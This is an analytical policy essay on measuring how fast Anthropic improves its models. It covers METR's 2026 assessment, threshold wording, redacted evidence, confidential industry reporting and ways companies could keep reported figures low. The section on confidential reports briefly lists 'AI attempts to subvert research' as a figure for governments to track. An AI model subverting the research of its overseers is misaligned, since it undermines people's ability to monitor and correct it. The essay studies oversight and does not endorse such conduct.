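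The agreement means less than it seems to, because both figures are weak. Anthropic itself had estimated in the spring that doubling the pace would take a gain of about 40 times. The gap may come from the assumed share of software improvement due to labour. If that share is 30 percent instead of half, tripling software improvement takes about 39 times as much labour. Nobody has measured the share well, so a reported twelvefold gain could mean that progress has doubled or that it has sped up much less.

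### Anthropic's index and METR's assessment

Anthropic also measures progress directly, using its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which adds internal tests to the public ones. It draws a line through the scores of its best models over time and checks whether the line has become steeper.

The estimated acceleration depends on where the steeper part begins. In April 2026, after Mythos Preview, Anthropic calculated that if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. If it came one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth had risen from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times. With so few models after the change, a single unusually good model could produce most of the apparent acceleration.

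According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

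METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The index gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the earlier figures were too low, part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration is measurement error.

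METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. He also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention the kind of task.

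### Crossing a threshold

These estimates mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy contains a capability threshold, a level of ability or progress at which the company has said it will add safeguards or change its plans. Anthropic had recently rewritten this threshold. Chan and colleagues quote the earlier version, which referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". As Cotra summarises the version in force from July 2026, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI is plausibly the cause.

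The new wording is more specific but still open to interpretation. If AI was already contributing much to research in 2025, it had already raised the pace in METR's comparison period, so the true acceleration is greater than it appears. It is also unclear how much of the doubling AI has to cause. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the gain, AI alone raised it to about 1.7. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but someone who required AI alone to double the pace could disagree.

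The company's own documents changed over three months.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of that report | Best estimate just below 2, but plausibly above it |
| Late September | Report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Early November | Amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
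| 9 November | Report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model had not met it, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company had met it |

METR had read the private August report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two". In Anthropic's defence, the private report also said that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers of the public version could not have known how close the figure was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed the threshold.

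The public wording was not false, but the estimate of 1.97 had such a wide margin of error that the true value was about as likely to be above 2 as below it. The company that chose which side to report would also have to act on the answer.

In November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The declaration is consistent with the report on Mythos 5.2, which concerned only that model.

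Acting on expectations has a clear advantage when most available measurements describe the past, because a company that waits for proof of acceleration may get it only after the next model is already helping to build its successor. But outsiders cannot do much with a forecast based on confidential plans, whereas they can, at least in principle, compare an observation with data. The declaration also let Anthropic avoid deciding whether METR had been right about the July models.

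### The case for redaction

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from the assessment. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

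That reason is serious. If the evidence shows which training methods worked, or how a company divides its compute between experiments, publishing it could help competitors catch up and speed up the whole industry. Publishing the unemployment rate doesn't carry this risk, because the figure doesn't help anyone cause unemployment.

But a company could give the same reason for withholding almost anything it would prefer not to discuss, and some kinds of evidence would help a rival far more than others. Chan and colleagues rate their metrics by sensitivity, with the division of compute rated highly sensitive and staff surveys hardly sensitive. If an independent evaluator applied ratings like these before seeing the results, a company would find it harder to withhold an embarrassing figure by calling it confidential.

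The redactions include METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause of the current acceleration, as Cotra notes, and its analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes. The public can therefore examine the index, which shows that progress sped up, but has to trust METR on why it did and how long it may continue. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remain uncertain how to combine it. Publishing it might therefore not settle these questions, but it would let other experts disagree with METR's interpretation.

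The agreement protected METR's conclusions by letting it publish its overall judgements freely, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and tell readers whether its findings depended on that evidence. METR's earlier terms were weaker, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review, though it redacted nothing and they changed no conclusions.

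METR still depends on the companies' goodwill. It has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and says on its website that they have given it access to their models. A career statistician such as Harold Goldstein could at least keep his salary after displeasing the White House, but METR has no legal right to return to a company whose figures it has criticised. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, but that would give legislators only a single look at one company.

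### Confidential reports and industry totals

Chan and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies report sensitive figures to a government in confidence, and the government may publish only industry totals. They suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, AI attempts to subvert research, how compute is allocated, and compute's share of R&D spending.

An industry-wide figure can hide the company that officials should worry about. Suppose five companies of equal size each devote 20 percent of their compute to AI systems working on their own research. If one of them raises its share to 80 percent, the industry average rises only to 32 percent. The public, seeing only the average, would notice a moderate change, while officials with the individual reports could identify the company and visit it.

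Totals also protect secrets poorly when there are few companies. If only two report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. With five companies of equal size, each could work out only the average of its four rivals, which is much less useful, but it would still learn from a sudden jump that a rival had found a profitable way to use AI in research.

The companies would first have to count the same things. One might classify an AI system's work tuning a training run as research, while another might classify it as training. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies develop standard formats now, and suggest voluntary commitments or government-run information sharing to overcome their reluctance to go first. California already requires large frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but these descriptions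 don't give officials a series of figures to track from year to year.

Somebody would also have to check the reports, but this need not take many people. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it four times a year at five companies would take about 550 person-weeks a year, or roughly a dozen full-time staff. They would need to know a great deal about AI research, and ideally they would not work for the office that promotes the industry.

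### If a number could stop a company

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stricter rules in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block risky training runs. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Officials would need some measure to decide which runs were risky and which models were "much stronger", and the figures discussed here are obvious candidates.

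Anthropic currently has reasons to report both high and low figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as telling investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. Investors who believe this would probably welcome a report that progress has doubled. Anthropic's safety policy gives it a reason to report a low figure, because a high one brings obligations. If a high figure could also stop training for months, nearly all the pressure would be to report a low one, and Campbell's law would apply fully.

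A company could keep its reported numbers low in many ways without inventing data. Managers could ask a person to approve every AI recommendation, so that the survey recorded a human decision. They could classify time spent supervising AI as ordinary research. Staff who own shares might remember AI as less helpful than it was. If a waiting period applied to any model that scored ten points higher than the last, a company could train two models that each gained six. Both would fall below the limit, as did the thefts that Washington's police valued at $49.

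Companies would also have room to dispute how the trigger is defined. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink their plans if AI does more than half of AI research. But AI might write nearly all of a company's code while people choose every important experiment. AI's share of the research would then depend on whether officials counted lines of code, hours or decisions. Lorica similarly asks what regulators would treat as AI-driven self-improvement.

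Payroll and compute records would be harder to distort, because a company needs accurate ones to run its business. Evaluators inside the company could compare these records with the surveys. If staff reported that AI hardly mattered while the company's AI systems used half its compute, someone would have to explain the difference. The comparison works best if evaluators can see the original records and choose which ones to examine.

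A rule triggered by a company's expectations would create a different problem, because it would discourage companies from disclosing them. Anthropic's declaration of 10 November was fairly candid, since it conceded more than the company's evidence from current models established. If the same statement had halted its research for three months, its lawyers would probably have advised it to wait for firmer evidence. Officials could reduce that temptation by using a company's forecasts only to decide when to send evaluators, and the evaluators' findings to decide whether to stop any work.

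The rule would also have to cover every leading company at once, or it would penalize companies for being open, as Mondale thought the Job Corps cuts had penalized openness. Anthropic is the only company for which METR has published an assessment of this depth, so a pause that depended on such assessments would, for now, fall on Anthropic because it had let METR in. Anthropic is right to treat slowing down, in its prospectus, as something the whole industry must do together, though that position also suits its business.
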